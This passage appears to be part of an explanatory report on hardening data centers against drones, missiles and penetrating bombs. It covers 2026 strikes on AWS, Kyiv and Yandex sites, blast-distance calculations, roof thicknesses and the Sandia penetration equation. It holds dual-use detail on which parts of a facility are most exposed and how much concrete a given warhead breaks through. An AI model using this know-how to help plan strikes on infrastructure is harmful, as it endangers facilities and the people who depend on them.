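# Underground and Blast-Hardened Data Centers and Their Protective Limits

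## What hardening means and which weapons it is measured against

An underground data center is a computing facility inside a bunker, a mine or a mountain. A blast-hardened data center usually stands on the surface and is strengthened against explosions. Hardening means building or strengthening a structure so that it keeps working after a stated weapon effect. The practice developed to protect command posts, missile bases and weapons stores. Data center owners had less reason to consider it until 2026, when Iranian strikes hit three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to two analysts writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

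The word "stated" in that definition means a designer has to settle which weapon the building will face, how many hits it must take, and what must still work afterward. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Security Engineering Facilities Planning Manual* (2008), a planning team writes down the assets, the threats to them, the degree of protection and any constraints at the start of a project. The department wanted a standard method because some earlier projects were protected against unrealistic threats and others had unreasonably little protection. The manual deals with terrorists, criminals and spies, so its weapons are things like vehicle bombs, but the method also applies to air attack. The design depends only on the weapon and how it arrives, regardless of who the attacker is.

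A penetrator is a bomb or warhead with a thick, narrow steel case that buries itself before exploding. Cover that is thick enough for one penetrator may be too thin for two on the same spot. *Defeating Hard and Deeply Buried Targets in 2035* (Hart, 2012) describes a tactic in which a second penetrator follows immediately behind the first.

### The parts of an AI data center

After a blast, a data center still needs working servers, cooling, power and network connections. The servers stand in data halls, in cabinets called racks. A common Nvidia model packs 72 AI chips into a rack a little over 2 meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical non-AI rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Liquid coolant carries the heat off the chips through metal plates and passes it to water,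 which takes it out of the hall to chillers or cooling towers in the open air. Electricity comes in through a substation and reaches the racks through transformers, switchgear and uninterruptible power supplies, which McKinsey's *Beyond compute* counts as basic power equipment. Diesel generators take over when the grid fails. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 of them. Fiber-optic cables connect the halls to each other and to users.

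Much of this plant sits outdoors, while the servers and networking equipment, which make up roughly two-thirds of a typical site's capital cost, are indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies AI data centers on satellite images by their cooling units, rows of generators and substation, and an attacker with the same images can do the same. The sites are also very large. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometers.

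### Three ways to build

The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) groups hardened structures by the position of the working space's roof: above ground, less than 20 meters down, or 20 meters and deeper. Construction methods roughly match these groups. The council's examples are all foreign military sites, and most are much smaller than a modern data center, but they include actual thicknesses.

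A strengthened surface building relies on thick reinforced concrete, sometimes with earth banked against its sides so that a blast wave flows over it more easily. The council's example is a desert bunker where workers fill chemical weapons. It has concrete walls 1 meter thick and 8 meters of concrete, rock and soil above the ceiling.

To make a cut-and-cover bunker, builders dig a pit, build a concrete box in it and bury the box. The soil and rock above an underground room is called its overburden, or cover. One national command bunker on the outskirts of a city of 250,000 people has a concrete roof 2 meters thick. Above the roof, from bottom to top, are 3 meters of compacted soil, 1 meter of reinforced concrete, 3 meters of crushed rock, another meter of concrete and 3 more meters of soil. The two concrete layers above the roof are burster slabs, meant to make a bomb explode early or deflect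 it. Builders had to put all 13 meters of material in place, including the roof.

Tunnelers dig mined rooms into a hillside, where the existing rock provides cover, so more protection mostly means a longer tunnel. The council describes a missile tunnel with 120 meters of overburden and a command complex under 400 to 700 meters of quartzite sandstone. Most underground command complexes and missile tunnels are less than 250 meters deep. The rock protects the rooms from above, but people and vehicles still have to get in. The missile tunnel has two portals, or surface entrances, and its blast doors are 1 meter thick.

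### The weapons, from lightest to heaviest

The cheapest serious threat is the one-way attack drone, an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. Iran's Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kg and costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Published estimates of its warhead's weight vary. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a payload of 20 to 50 kg. Iran Watch, which tracks Iranian weapons programs, puts the warhead at 40 to 50 kg, and *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) puts it at 40 to 90 kg. Some of the spread probably comes from differences between versions, since Russia has produced new warheads for the drone and Iran Watch covers only the Iranian ones. A cautious designer would plan for a 90 kg warhead. Iran has also fitted some Shaheds with a steel casing so that they get further into a hardened target before exploding.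 Most of Iran's attack drones fly to a fixed point programmed before launch, which is enough to hit a data center because it doesn't move.

Ballistic missiles carry roughly ten times as much. Iran Watch lists payloads from 350 kg to 1,500 kg for Iran's arsenal, though the top figure is Iran's own, and three European governments have argued that one version of that missile could hold only about 750 kg. Accuracy has improved more than payload. Half of the old Shahab-1 missiles would land within about 500 meters of the aim point, and half of the newer Zolfaghars within 10 to 30 meters. A Zolfaghar therefore threatens a chosen building or substation, while a Shahab-1 threatens only the campus as a whole. Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, belong in the same class, but Iran Watch lists the payloads of Iran's cruise missiles as unknown.

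From here up, nearly every weapon needs an aircraft overhead, so air defenses start to matter as much as the concrete. Standard American general-purpose bombs come in 500, 1,000 and 2,000 lb sizes, and the US Navy's *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)* describes a guidance kit that fits all three. Most air forces have similar weapons.

Penetrating bombs often carry less explosive than other bombs. Their hardened steel casing sets them apart, and Ryan Brobst, a munitions expert quoted by Michigan Public (2025), calls it a common misconception that they depend on a huge charge. The American BLU-109, in the 2,000 lb class, has an inch-thick forged steel case around 550 lb of explosive and a delayed fuze in the tail. The newest American weapon in the 5,000 lb class is the GBU-72. King's *Eglin AFB test squadron releases GBU-72 for first time* reports that it is meant for fighters as well as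 bombers, so an attacker does not need heavy bombers to deliver it. US forces first used it in combat in early 2026, against Iranian anti-ship missile facilities near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-72 Advanced 5,000-Pound Penetrator (A5K)*. The United States has supplied Israel with penetrators of both classes.

The GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator is the only weapon in the 30,000 lb class, and only the United States owns it. The B-2 bomber is the only aircraft that carries it in service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* lists its explosive weight as 5,740 lb. Markings on one live bomb, shown in photographs in The War Zone's *Our Best Look Yet At The Massive Ordnance Penetrator Bunker Buster Bomb*, indicate about 5,342 lb of explosive out of a total weight of 27,125 lb. By either figure, explosive makes up about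 one-fifth of the weapon's weight. B-2s dropped 14 of these bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so a designer cannot assume that a site would be hit only once, even by a weapon this large.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine states with nuclear weapons and an estimated 12,187 warheads among them in January 2026. One kiloton, a small yield for a nuclear weapon, equals 1,000 metric tons of TNT, or about 400 times the weight of explosive in a GBU-57. In 2005 the National Research Council judged that only nuclear weapons could destroy targets deep underground or in tunnels. The GBU-57 first flew three years later, so conventional weapons may now be able to destroy a few of the shallowest of these targets. The council also judged that even the American nuclear arsenal at the time could not physically destroy some of the most important buried sites.

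| Weapon class | Weight of warhead or bomb | Who has it | Source for weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone (Shahed-136) | 20–90 kg | Iran, Russia, the Houthis in Yemen; the US has a reverse-engineered copy | CSIS, Iran Watch, Reed |
| Ballistic missile (Iranian types) | 350–1,500 kg | Iran, which has also supplied Russia and the Houthis; many states build their own | Iran Watch |
| General-purpose bomb | 230, 450 or 910 kg | Most air forces | US Navy |
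| 2,000 lb penetrator | 910 kg, including 250 kg of explosive | US, Israel and others | Hart |
| 5,000 lb penetrator | 2,270 kg | US, Israel | King |
| 30,000 lb penetrator | 12,300–13,600 kg, including 2,400–2,600 kg of explosive | US only | Air & Space Forces Magazine, The War Zone |
| Nuclear weapon | Rated by yield, usually in kilotons | US, Russia, UK, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel | n/a |

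### Three ways a facility fails

A hardened data center fails most obviously when a bomb destroys its rooms. The bomb may get inside before it explodes, or it may stop short and bring the roof down with ground shock, the stress wave that an explosion sends through soil or rock.

Equipment is sometimes destroyed even when the rooms survive. A shock too weak to collapse a roof can still throw spall, meaning fragments from the inner face of the concrete, across a data hall, and can shake the racks and their coolant pipes. Designers have long treated shock to equipment as a separate problem. A hardened-structures manual whose contents Engineers Edge reproduces has a chapter on earth shock and shock mounting, with separate sections for light equipment on the building's frame and for heavy equipment. Blast can also come in through the entrance. The US Air Force built a version of the BLU-109 for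 tunnels, with an explosive that keeps pressure high for longer in confined spaces. Hart lists several ways to use it, from exploding it at the portal to skipping it off the ground and through the door, but adds that several barriers in a row or a complicated entrance can make it useless.

Functional defeat means stopping a buried facility from working without destroying its rooms, for example by closing its entrances or cutting its power or cooling. It is an old idea among military planners. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Threats Go Deep*, an official named Curtin said of trying to smash an underground facility, "That's not the right answer," and preferred to go after the entrances. According to Hart, American planners had begun to play down the term by 2000 because it focused attention on what was inside the facility, when the networks outside were targets too. Hart lists air intakes,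 blast valves (which close an air duct when a pressure wave arrives), water chillers and diesel generators among the things a typical bunker needs.

A data center is more exposed to functional defeat than a command post, which only has to keep some people and radios going. An AI data center has to continuously move more than 100 kilowatts of heat from every rack to the outside air, and an outdoor chiller is a reasonable target for a 50 kg warhead. Functional defeat is probably the most likely failure for a well-buried data center. It may also be the easiest to recover from, if the owner has spare transformers and chillers and can clear the entrance, because the expensive hardware below is still intact.

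### Why "bombproof" needs a named weapon

Hardening has to be defined against a particular weapon, because a roof that withstands a 50 kg drone warhead may give no protection against a 2,000 lb penetrator. The weapon's weight alone doesn't determine the design either. The US Army's *Design & Analysis of Hardened Structures to Conventional Weapons Effects* (1986) separates weapons that penetrate, explode on contact or explode at a distance, and the same charge loads a wall quite differently in each case.

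A bunker's rating also goes out of date, because it applies only to the weapons of a particular year. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States judged some Iraqi bunkers to be beyond the reach of the BLU-109 and produced a 5,000 lb bomb for them before the war ended. After later tests showed that 2,000 lb penetrators did not work against facilities under rock, it developed a bomb in the 30,000 lb class. Defenders also designed better roofs, which made some BLU-109s explode too early or fail to explode.

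Buyers will find such claims hard to check. The US Department of Defense's *Design and Analysis of Hardened Structures to Conventional Weapons Effects* (2002) is restricted to US government agencies, their contractors and certain allied countries. The ratings that the data center industry publishes measure expected downtime and spare equipment, not blast resistance. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* gives the example of a site that needs ten transformers and buys eleven. The eleventh can replace one that breaks down, but it isn't enough if an explosion wrecks four standing in a row.

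An engineer could test a claim such as "after two 2,000 lb penetrators hit the roof, four-fifths of the servers will be running again within a day, and they can run for a month without grid power."

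## Above-ground buildings against drones and missiles

The data centers that drones struck in 2026 were ordinary commercial buildings, and their owners had planned for burglars, fires and power cuts. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the usual security is high fences, controlled access and cameras, which guard against people on the ground. The strikes therefore provide a baseline for the damage that fairly light weapons do to an unhardened site.

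### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third center, in Bahrain, by striking nearby. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* points out that Amazon's first statement mentioned only "objects" that caused sparks and a fire. A fuller statement, quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, listed structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from fighting the fires. Servers that survive an explosion and a fire can still fail if sprinklers or hoses soak them.

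Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that a fault in one zone leaves the others running. The UAE region has three zones, and the strikes seriously impaired two of them. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery "given the nature of the physical damage involved," according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). 404 Media reported that Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

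Six months later, on September 15, Amazon said it could not restore any data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services can withstand (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*). In March Amazon had mentioned only one damaged facility in Bahrain, so either the damage was wider than it first looked or later strikes added to it. Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon was still replacing equipment and had no reopening date.

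Accounts differ on which weapons were used. Amazon blames drones, and Kahn writes "drones or missiles." In *Пора исследовать методы выведения ЦОД из строя и их защиты*, a column in Russia's state newspaper, the military commentator Ramm (2026) writes that Iran broke the outer structure with ballistic missiles and then used drones to complete the destruction. Amazon's version is probably more reliable, because its staff were dealing with the damage and Ramm cites only an earlier article in the same newspaper. The difference matters to designers because a ballistic missile carries roughly ten times as much explosive as a drone.

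### Kyiv

Russia attacked data centers in Kyiv repeatedly in September. After drone strikes on September 23, about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems, according to *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). One provider, Utels, lost power at a damaged data center that held its core network equipment, but reconnected most customers within about two hours. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network. Ukraine's prime minister said about ten Kyiv data centers were damaged that month, according to *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів* (Pervak).

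Outcomes varied a great deal between sites:

- Datagroup's center, in an office building, took damage on September 25, but the company kept every service running from backup sites.
- Cosmonova's center, in another office building, had to shut down the next day, which interrupted several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes both attacks.
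- A strike destroyed the dline.ua center, and its owner moved all services and customer data to backup sites.
- CityHost.UA lost its hardware, and MiroHost lost the whole facility that held its equipment.
- The Parkovyi center closed permanently after repeated strikes. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026) lists these last cases among about a dozen.

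Ramm writes that most Ukrainian centers occupied converted buildings that protected them only from rain and wind, but that each still took several hits to disable. Ramm has an interest in presenting the campaign as methodical, but Russia did return to the same targets. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026) reports that Russian forces hit one Kyiv center twice on the morning of September 27. A surface building therefore has to survive more than one drone, and the second may arrive while firefighters are still inside.

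### Yandex and Sberbank

Ukraine answered in October with drone strikes on data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Drones hit the center in Sasovo on October 8, the one in Kaluga on October 9 and one near Vladimir on October 11. The Sasovo center caught fire and stopped completely, as did the one near Vladimir. The strike on Kaluga disabled "several modules" while others kept working. Yandex had called Kaluga its most powerful site in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Kaluga's separate modules seem to have limited the damage, but Yandex has not published enough detail to rule out that the attack was lighter than the other two.

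Yandex had prepared for smaller failures. It has six data centers, and in regular exercises it switched one off and made the remaining five carry its work, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode, which Eldar Murtazin, an analyst quoted in the article, took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that taxi, payment and delivery services failed across Russia and in several neighboring countries, and that people with diabetes had trouble reaching glucose-monitoring services.

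Replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months, according to outside IT-market sources in Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). Yandex itself gave no date. Much of the delay comes from a worldwide shortage of computing hardware, especially AI chips. The struck sites also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, used to train AI models. They run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. As of October 12, nobody outside the company knew whether the supercomputers had survived.

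Within days Ukraine also struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region. The data center had no users yet, so the strike was presumably meant to delay or deter its completion.

Backups protect data far better than they protect computing capacity. Datagroup and dline.ua stayed in business because they could run their fairly modest services elsewhere. An AI company can copy a trained model to another continent in hours, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and few owners keep a second cluster of that size idle. An AI data center therefore has more reason than an ordinary one to protect its hardware.

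### How blast weakens with distance

The Bahrain drone did its damage without hitting the building. To estimate what a near miss like that does, engineers start with scaled distance, which is the distance from an explosion divided by the cube root of the charge weight:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance in meters and W is the weight of the explosive in kilograms of TNT. Two explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure, so a table made from small test charges also works for large ones. The formula uses a cube root because a charge's weight grows with the cube of its diameter. A charge eight times heavier is twice as wide and produces the same pressure at twice the distance.

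If a drone warhead with 50 kg of explosive goes off on the ground 10 meters from a wall, the scaled distance Z is 10 divided by the cube root of 50 (3.68), or about 2.7 m/kg^(1/3). *Airblast Parameters from TNT Spherical Air Burst and Hemispherical Surface Burst* (Kingery and Bulmash, 1984) provides the standard curves, which are fitted to test data. At a Z of 2.7, they give a peak overpressure of about 140 kilopascals (kPa) above the normal air pressure of 101 kPa. A wall that faces the explosion reflects the wave, which raises the pressure on its surface to about 430 kPa.

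| Distance from 50 kg of TNT | Scaled distance (m/kg^(1/3)) | Overpressure in open air | Pressure on a facing wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.4 | 690 kPa | 3,400 kPa |
| 10 m | 2.7 | 140 kPa | 430 kPa |
| 20 m | 5.4 | 37 kPa | 86 kPa |
| 50 m | 13.6 | 10 kPa | 21 kPa |

Moving the explosion from 5 to 20 meters away cuts the pressure on the wall by a factor of about 40. A missile with 500 kg of explosive produces the same pressures at about 21.5 meters as a 50 kg warhead does at 10 meters, so ten times the explosive roughly doubles the danger distance.

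The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings* (2003) gives rough damage thresholds in open-air overpressure. Sheet-metal panels buckle at about 8 to 12 kPa, unreinforced block walls fail at about 12 to 20 kPa, and reinforced concrete buildings suffer severe damage at about 40 to 60 kPa. By those figures, the 50 kg warhead would buckle sheet-metal panels at 50 meters and severely damage a reinforced concrete building at 10 meters.

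The second conclusion is too gloomy. Thresholds of this kind suit large explosions, whose pressure lasts long enough to keep pushing as a wall bends. The pressure from 50 kg at 10 meters is gone within about a hundredth of a second, before a heavy wall has moved far. What counts then is the total push, or impulse, which the same curves put at about 930 newton-seconds on each square meter of facing wall. Dividing the impulse by the wall's weight gives a rough speed:

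- Metal cladding at 15 kg per square meter would leave at about 60 meters per second, tearing off its fastenings and flying into the hall.
- A concrete-block wall at 250 kg per square meter would start to move at about 4 meters per second. Without steel inside, it has almost no strength in bending, so it would break up and fall inward.
- A reinforced concrete wall 30 cm thick weighs about 720 kg per square meter and would start at 1.3 meters per second. If it spans 4 meters and has ordinary reinforcement, the steel should stop it after a bend of one or two centimeters.

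These figures ignore openings and the shape of the building, but the differences between the three materials are large enough to hold even if the figures are well off. A data hall with solid concrete walls should survive a near miss that would strip a metal-clad hall to its frame. The curves also assume bare explosive. A real warhead has a metal case, and some of the explosive's energy goes into breaking the case into fast fragments. Concrete 30 cm thick should stop most fragments from a drone, while cladding and the thin coils of a chiller stop very few.

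### A direct hit on the roof

When a drone lands on the roof, the distance to the explosive is close to zero and the pressure is high enough to crush concrete. Designers therefore use tests with the explosive lying on the slab instead of the curves for walls. Morishita and colleagues (2000) found that a charge blew a hole through a reinforced concrete slab if the slab's thickness in centimeters was less than about 2.0 times the cube root of the charge in grams. Between about 2.0 and 3.6 times the cube root, the slab held but concrete spalled off the underside.

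Those limits are about 74 cm and 1.3 meters for a 50 kg warhead, and about 90 cm and 1.6 meters for the 90 kg warhead that a cautious designer would assume. The tests used small charges on small slabs, so these full-size figures are approximate. The figures also leave out the drone's momentum and the steel casings that Iran has fitted to some Shaheds, both of which would require more concrete.

A 30 cm wall may be enough for a near miss at 10 meters, but a roof must be four or five times as thick to take a direct hit without throwing fragments onto the racks. Concrete 1.3 meters thick weighs about 3.2 metric tons per square meter. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, or 9,300 square meters, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A one-story building that size would need about 12,000 cubic meters of concrete for its roof, weighing about 30,000 metric tons.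 The columns and foundations of an existing building could not carry that weight. Owners can add blast walls to an existing data center, but a roof this thick practically requires a new building.

A light roof barely slows the drone. If the warhead goes off inside, the walls trap the hot gases and the pressure lasts much longer than it would outdoors. Fragments cut coolant pipes and cables across the hall, and putting out the fire causes the water damage that Amazon reported.

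### Ways to strengthen a surface site

Two public American manuals cover much of the relevant engineering, although neither deals with drones. The US Department of Defense's *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions* (2008), known as UFC 3-340-02, was written for facilities that make and store explosives. It gives methods for calculating blast loads inside and outside a building and for designing concrete and steel to absorb them. A wall with special diagonal reinforcement, called lacing, can bend by up to 12 degrees at its supports and still hold together. Bending that far ruins the wall, but whatever is behind it may be undamaged.

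*DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (UFC 4-010-01, 2018) sets basic rules for preventing mass casualties in ordinary military buildings. The rules cover distance from roads and parking, laminated glass, resistance to collapse and an emergency switch for the ventilation. They apply mainly to buildings where 11 or more people routinely work, above a minimum density. Many data halls would fall outside them, even with billions of dollars of chips inside. If an owner cites this manual, that shows concern for the staff but is little evidence that the servers are protected.

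Distance from the perimeter is the cheapest protection against a truck bomb, because under the cube-root rule, doubling the distance lowers the peak blast pressure as much as making the bomb eight times smaller. It doesn't protect against a drone, which can fly over the fence. Spacing equipment apart inside the site still helps, because a single warhead then reaches less of it. If two transformers stand 20 meters apart, a drone that destroys one exposes the other to about 37 kPa of blast pressure and a spray of fragments. A concrete wall between them would stop most of the fragments.

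Another approach is to build a sacrificial outer roof or steel cage a few meters above the building, which sets off the warhead before it reaches the real roof. According to the Kingery and Bulmash curves, 50 kg exploding 3 meters above a roof gives the slab directly below about three times the impulse of the 10-meter near miss. This load is severe and might make a 30 cm slab crack and shed concrete, but it affects only a patch of the roof and is far smaller than the load from an explosion in contact with it. A drone with a short-delay fuze can still break through the outer layer and explode on the real roof.

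Netting is a weaker version of the cage. It can tangle a small quadcopter, but a Shahed weighs about 200 kg and flies at about 185 km/h, which gives it as much kinetic energy as a small car at 75 km/h. Only a net of steel cable on strong posts can stop it, and the warhead may still go off on impact. Light netting over a data center mostly protects against small drones and dropped grenades, which did not cause the damage in the Gulf or Russia.

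Compartments limit how much one hit can destroy. Strong fire-rated walls between halls, with separate coolant loops, power feeds and sprinkler zones, keep fire and water damage in one hall from spreading to the next. Kaluga may be an example. Compartments do not reduce the chance of a hit, and they help less when the attacker sends a drone for each compartment.

Cooling and power equipment is the hardest part to protect. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace: "If you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline." Ramm also considers this equipment more exposed than the servers, which often sit in an inner building with its own walls and roof. But Ramm notes that an attacker who wants to disable the site permanently has to reach the servers, because chillers and substations can be repaired, while AI servers are scarce. Destroying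 cooling or power equipment may stop a data center within minutes, but the outage lasts longer if the servers are destroyed. A defender with limited money could reasonably put the concrete around the servers and buy spare chillers.

Transformers, switchgear and pumps can go behind blast walls or indoors. Chillers and cooling towers can't go in a sealed enclosure because they need a large flow of outside air. Walls around them with an open top can stop fragments from the side but not a drone from above. Designers can also spread the units around the building and install more than the site needs, so that enough keep running if a cluster is lost.

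Shooting drones down reduces the number of hits, but Ramm warns that debris from a destroyed drone can still seriously damage a data center's cooling towers, pipes and cable ducts. Ramm therefore recommends mobile missile systems around the site rather than machine guns beside it. Protection against falling debris and fragments is worth having even where air defenses are good. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom Kahn quotes, thinks data centers in the Middle East may need missile defense.

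### Ukraine's protected substations

Ukraine's electricity grid has provided the best wartime test of these ideas. Russia began a sustained campaign against the grid in October 2022, and large transformers in open-air substations were among the main targets. These transformers are expensive, heavy and slow to replace, much like the equipment in a data center's yard. Ukraine responded with three tiers of protection.

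The first tier consists of sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages filled with stone. Crews stack them around a transformer to stop fragments and absorb the force of near misses, but leave the top open. The second tier is a reinforced concrete shelter around and over the transformer, meant to stop a direct hit by a Shahed-type drone. The third is a much heavier structure intended to resist missiles.

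Cost and building time rise steeply from one tier to the next. Local crews can use a digger to fill gabions with stone. A concrete shelter needs foundations, cranes and engineers who can work next to high-voltage equipment, and the heaviest structures are major construction projects that Russia can attack before they are finished. Ukrainian officials have credited the concrete shelters with saving transformers when drones hit the shelters. This is some evidence that the second tier works, but a government at war has good reason to publicize its successes and keep quiet about its failures.

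The third tier has been more contentious. Critics could argue that the money could instead buy air defense, which protects everything in the area it covers, and that a missile can still disable the lines and switchgear outside the shelter. Supporters could answer that concrete still protects equipment after interceptors run out. The argument over protecting the grid also became political. In September 2024 the supervisory board of Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, dismissed its chief executive, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, amid accusations that the company had not protected its substations well enough. Two independent board members resigned and called the dismissal politically motivated.

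The first two tiers should transfer well to a data center's own substation and generators, but they transfer less well to the rest of the site. A data hall covers thousands of square meters, so shielding it with the same thickness of concrete costs far more than shielding a compact transformer. Transformers also turn less than 1 percent of the power passing through them into heat, which a shelter with modest vents can release. Chillers have to shed the heat of the whole data hall, so they cannot work in the same kind of shelter.

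### Russia's recommendations

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development approved recommendations for protecting data centers in October, less than three weeks after the first Yandex strike. They cover sites in design, under construction or in operation, whoever owns them, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). An industry task force sorted critical data centers into three categories:

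- K1 covers strategic facilities whose damage would disrupt government functions for an hour or more.
- K2 covers facilities that support economically or socially important systems in a region or an industry.
- K3 covers corporate data centers whose loss would mainly hurt the company.

New K1 sites should go underground or into bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). For existing sites, the ministry recommends making them harder to see from the air and protecting them with layers of physical reinforcement, electronic jamming and other anti-drone systems. Protective structures should keep server halls, cooling and power working, a sensible requirement given that Amazon lost power as well as parts of its buildings in the Gulf. The ministry also wants a coordination center to connect operators with emergency services,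 police and the military.

The categories rank sites by the consequences of losing them, which helps to decide which sites to protect first. They don't specify which weapons a site must withstand, so they can't be used to decide how thick a roof should be. The one-hour test also favors services that people use minute by minute. A cluster that trains AI models could be out for a month without interrupting any government function, so it would probably rank as K3 even if its chips were very hard to replace. Yandex is a private company, but its outages affected banks, shops and an airport's website, so some of its sites would presumably count as K2.

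The industry representatives who spoke to the Russian newspaper Kommersant generally called the measures effective. Operators had already begun to install anti-drone netting after further attacks, the latest on facilities of the Federal Tax Service in the Nizhny Novgorod region. The full set of measures could raise data center providers' prices by up to 10 percent. An increase that small more likely reflects the cost of netting, jamming and reinforcement at existing sites than the cost of thick concrete roofs or new underground halls. The UAE, meanwhile, has put the plans for its Stargate AI campus under review.

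## How deep a penetrating bomb goes into soil, rock and concrete

Russia wants its most important new data centers underground, where a few meters of soil and concrete would stop a drone. To hit the rooms, an attacker would need a penetrating bomb. Such a bomb travels more than ten times as far through clay as through hard rock, so a penetration depth means little unless the material is named. A room also needs more cover than the penetration depth, because the explosion does damage below the bomb.

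### What brings a bomb to a stop

A falling penetrator hits with a fixed amount of energy, which it uses up breaking the material in front of it and pushing the pieces aside. Scientific American's *Why This Is the Only Bomb That Could Destroy Iran's Nuclear Bunker* (2025) puts the GBU-57's energy at impact at 800 to 900 megajoules, about the same as a Boeing 747 touching down. The bomb weighs about 12,300 kg, which implies a speed of around 370 meters per second, slightly faster than sound. It would stop in about 0.03 seconds in hard rock.

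In practice, the depth a bomb reaches rises roughly in line with its speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the bomb's energy, which would take it four times as deep if the ground resisted with the same force at every speed. But pushing material aside more quickly takes more force, so the bomb goes only about twice as deep.

Depth also grows with the bomb's weight per unit of frontal area. The ground resists mainly across the bomb's cross-section, while the bomb's whole weight keeps it moving, so penetrators are made long and narrow. The GBU-57 weighs more than five times as much as the 5,000 lb bomb that the United States built during the Gulf War, but it is also more than twice as wide, so both weigh between 22,000 and 25,000 kg per square meter of frontal area. At the same speed they should go almost equally deep, and the larger bomb's main advantage is that it carries far more explosive.

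How deep a bomb goes depends most on the ground it hits, because soil grains can slide past each other, while a bomb has to crush solid rock to get through it. "It depends enormously on the kind of rock," said Raymond Jeanloz, who worked on the National Research Council's 2005 study, in Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025).

### Why faster is not always deeper

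A faster bomb goes deeper only if it stays intact and travels straight. The National Research Council considered a nuclear penetrator whose parts could survive a deceleration of 10,000 times gravity. It could hit weak rock at 1,200 meters per second and reach a depth of 11 meters. It could hit medium-strength rock at no more than 700 meters per second, and it reached 3.7 meters. Harder rock therefore both slows the bomb sooner and lowers the impact speed it can survive.

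Sideways forces can also damage the bomb, because a long, narrow case bends easily. The council describes the best conditions for the W61, a nuclear penetrator that the United States canceled in 1992. The weapon had to strike within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the surface, with its body tilted less than 2 degrees from its direction of travel.

At still higher speeds, the pressure on the nose exceeds the strength of the steel, and the bomb wears away as it digs. A formula in Gsponer's *The B61-based "Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator"* puts the speed at which this erosion begins at roughly 900 meters per second for ordinary hard steel entering concrete, and about 1,500 for the strongest steels. Well above that speed, a steel rod digs about 1.8 times its own length, however fast it is going. In the concrete tests Gsponer collected, steel projectiles that stayed intact went 4 to 12 times their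 own length at 1,000 meters per second. A bomb that falls freely from 12,500 meters hits at 500 meters per second at most, so erosion is mainly a problem for missiles.

### The Sandia equation

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began firing and dropping penetrators into the ground in 1960 to find out whether a nuclear bomb could bury itself. More than 3,000 tests followed, in soil, ice, rock and concrete. Young (1997), in *Penetration Equations*, gives the latest version of a formula that Sandia first published in 1967 and fitted to this data. For impacts faster than 61 meters per second it is:

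D = 0.000018 × S × N × (m/A)^0.7 × (V − 30.5)

- D is the length of the bomb's path through the ground, in meters.
- S is a number for how easily the material lets a bomb through. Young gives 10 to 20 for moist clay, 8 to 10 for soil that builders have put back, 2 to 4 for dry cemented sand and about 0.9 for typical concrete.
- N describes the nose, and is about 1 for the slender, curved noses that most penetrators have.
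- m/A is the bomb's mass in kilograms divided by its cross-section in square meters.
- V is the impact speed in meters per second.

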